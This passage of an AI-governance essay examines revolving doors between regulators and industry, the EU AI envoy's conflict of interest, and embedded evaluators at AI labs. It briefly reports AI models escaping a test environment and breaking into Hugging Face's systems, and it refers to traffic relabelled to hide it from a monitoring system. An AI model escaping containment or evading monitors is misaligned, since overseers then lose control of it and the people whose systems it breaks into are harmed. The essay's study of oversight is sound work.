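Studies of banking and finance suggest the opposite. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used a large sample of public CVs to follow US bank regulators in and out of government. More people both joined and left the regulators when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, regulators should have left for banks mostly when enforcement was lax. Lucca and colleagues think this fits "regulatory schooling", in which regulators learn skills that banks will pay for, and strict enforcement makes those skills more valuable. But officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules also have a reason to make those rules complicated.

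Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster studied financial firms that hired former regulators and found that measures of the firms' risk fell after the new employee arrived. This suggests the firms were hiring for skill in managing risk and not only for connections at the agency. Tabakovic and Wollmann mention a similar finding that law firms defending companies against the US financial markets regulator prefer to hire its harsher prosecutors. Credit-rating analysts gave only slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined, and one study found that these analysts were more accurate overall.

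*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that when an agency's rules on a firm became much stricter (by one standard deviation), the firm appointed 10.3 to 28.9 per cent more former regulators. The firm may have needed help complying with the rules or wanted help resisting them. Either way, new AI laws will probably lead developers to recruit from public AI bodies just when those bodies need their staff most.

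The difference between patents and banking may come from how much one person can decide alone. A patent examiner rules on one application from one firm, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the supervisor's approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". A standards committee member has to persuade many others, so it is harder to do one developer a favour, though general leniency would still please any future employer. An evaluator who judges a single company is more like the patent examiner.

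### An adviser who still chairs a company

A part-time adviser can keep an industry job, which keeps their knowledge current but also leaves them with a conflict of interest. In late May 2026, Euronews revealed that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had chosen Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the engineering company Siemens, as the EU's first special envoy for industrial AI. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament raised concerns.

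Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reports that Snabe agreed to suspend his work on several boards, including those of Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, until his term ends in March 2027. The Commission also promised safeguards for when he returns to industry.

Campaign groups wrote to the Commission on 10 June to demand that it revoke the appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), quotes the Commission's rules, which require each commissioner to ensure "no conflict of interest" between a special adviser's duties and outside activities. EU staff rules, which also cover special advisers, forbid officials to deal with matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence. The Good Lobby's *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest* adds that Siemens spends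 at least €3.5 million a year lobbying in Brussels and has lobbied to narrow the AI Act. Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* quotes a Corporate Europe Observatory campaigner who says that Snabe owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies.

In September, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the complaint. The inquiry is narrower than some reactions suggest. According to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026), the Ombudsman asked the Commission to correct its failure to answer the June letter. She has not ruled on whether Snabe has a conflict of interest.

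The safeguards look weak for someone in this position. Suspending a board seat doesn't change what shares a person owns, and in September MLex still described Snabe as Siemens's chairman. If the campaigners are right about the shares, his advice could affect his own wealth. The Commission would lose little expertise by asking him to sell them, provided he agreed to. If it revoked the appointment, it would lose an adviser who knows how large manufacturers buy and use AI. But that knowledge is much easier to find elsewhere than the test scores of an unreleased model. Snabe could also share it at a public hearing, without a title that gives him regular access to officials.

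### Outsiders who work inside the company

Public inspectors already work inside nuclear plants, slaughterhouses and large banks, with access granted by law. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each plant, and that federal bank examiners are continuously present at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

In AI, the equivalent still depends on contracts, and the people who go into companies mostly come from nonprofits and private firms. After the METR employee's three weeks at Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even inside the company, the investigators could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had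 to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Larger arrangements followed in the autumn. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators had moved into Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and that the company cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can still redact confidential details, as it did in November. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. Evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

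OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called them credible but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-like access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Nobody has settled who should pay. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture can provide far more people than a nonprofit can. But it also helps businesses adopt AI, and it would be investing $1 billion in a service it can perform only if AI companies let it, which gives it a strong reason not to offend them.

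Access doesn't remove disagreement about what the evidence means, either. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its autumn assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. An embedded evaluator would therefore sometimes bring a committee a range of opinions instead of settled facts.

An evaluator who knew about the relabelled traffic could still tell a committee to require end-to-end tests of a monitoring system, including attempts to hide traffic from it, without naming the company or describing the trick. But the evaluator's contract has to allow them to share general lessons outside the company. A developer will want this clause to be narrow, and a standards body should ask to see the wording before it relies on the evaluator's advice.

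### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined US legislation that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Every frontier company would have to give these evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The plan also includes risk assessments, compulsory testing with a government power to block dangerous models, limits on how fast companies can use AI to build stronger AI, and moderating the pace of progress across the industry.

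According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks has reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic has already let evaluators in. A law requiring them would therefore require little extra work from it, while a competitor would have to start from nothing. Stigler would have expected a leading company to favour such a rule.

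That is not enough to prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which also requires harm to the public. Embedded evaluators would make it harder for Anthropic to hide its failures, and if the duty applies only to frontier companies, a small start-up would not have to pay for them. The charge of capture is more plausible for a limit on the whole industry's pace, which, depending on its design, could protect whichever companies are ahead when it begins. Congress could write that limit without taking the wording from any company, and still use what embedded evaluators learn to decide whether it is working.

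### Safeguards and what they cost

Charnock and colleagues warn against excluding everyone who has ever had ties to a frontier developer, because so few people have the necessary skills. Milder safeguards also lose some expertise, though how much depends on their details.

**Recusal.** A body gains little from a secondee if it bars them from every matter affecting their employer. It can instead bar them from particular decisions. For the clause on hacking exercises, a secondee could help work out which tools a model needs for a fair test, then leave the room when the committee sets the limit of 20. The committee would lose the secondee's opinion of the limit, but that is the advice it could trust least. The secondee should not choose the final exercises either, since their employer could then prepare its model for those exercises.

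If the host pays a secondee's salary, the secondee has one less reason to please the company, although they still expect to go back to it. This arrangement costs the host money but doesn't reduce the expertise available to it, and could attract more. Anthropic's planned $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, which would pay 250 people $800,000 each. A government that collected a tenth of that as a fee, as the FDA collects fees from drug companies, could choose and hire 25 people at the top of the market, but it would first have to lift its pay ceilings.

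Some senior US bank examiners have a one-year cooling-off period before they can accept paid work from a bank they supervised. This makes it riskier for them to go easy on a bank in the hope of a job there. It also protects companies' secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator bound by such a rule may be less likely to carry knowledge to a competitor than an employee, who can often move there directly.

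But the rule can put people off public service. An engineer who could earn $800,000 at a company but takes a government job at $195,000 for two years gives up about $1.2 million in pay. If a ban then keeps the engineer out of work for another year, the total rises to $2 million. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results don't justify such bans, partly because the hope of a good job later may make examiners work harder. Banking regulators already struggle to keep staff. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88 per cent of people who became regulators in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64 per cent of those who started in 2008, and the best educated tended to leave soonest.

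A government could pay former staff during the waiting period, or apply the ban only to companies they had personally assessed. A waiting period before someone joins a public body is harder to justify, because after a year away from a frontier company, a recruit would have lost much of the current knowledge that made them worth hiring.

Moving evaluators between companies stops them from becoming too friendly with the people they assess. But each newcomer then has to learn the company's systems, and flaws like the one in Anthropic's monitoring are hard to spot without that knowledge. If there aren't enough evaluators to rotate, colleagues who work elsewhere can occasionally review the evaluators' findings.

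Two engineers seconded from competing companies can challenge each other's claims about what is feasible, as 3GPP's members do. But they will say less about their own employers' failures while a competitor is listening. The standards body can avoid this by having each engineer work separately with its permanent staff, who then put one engineer's objections to the other without naming the source. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, each engineer may still guess who raised the objections.
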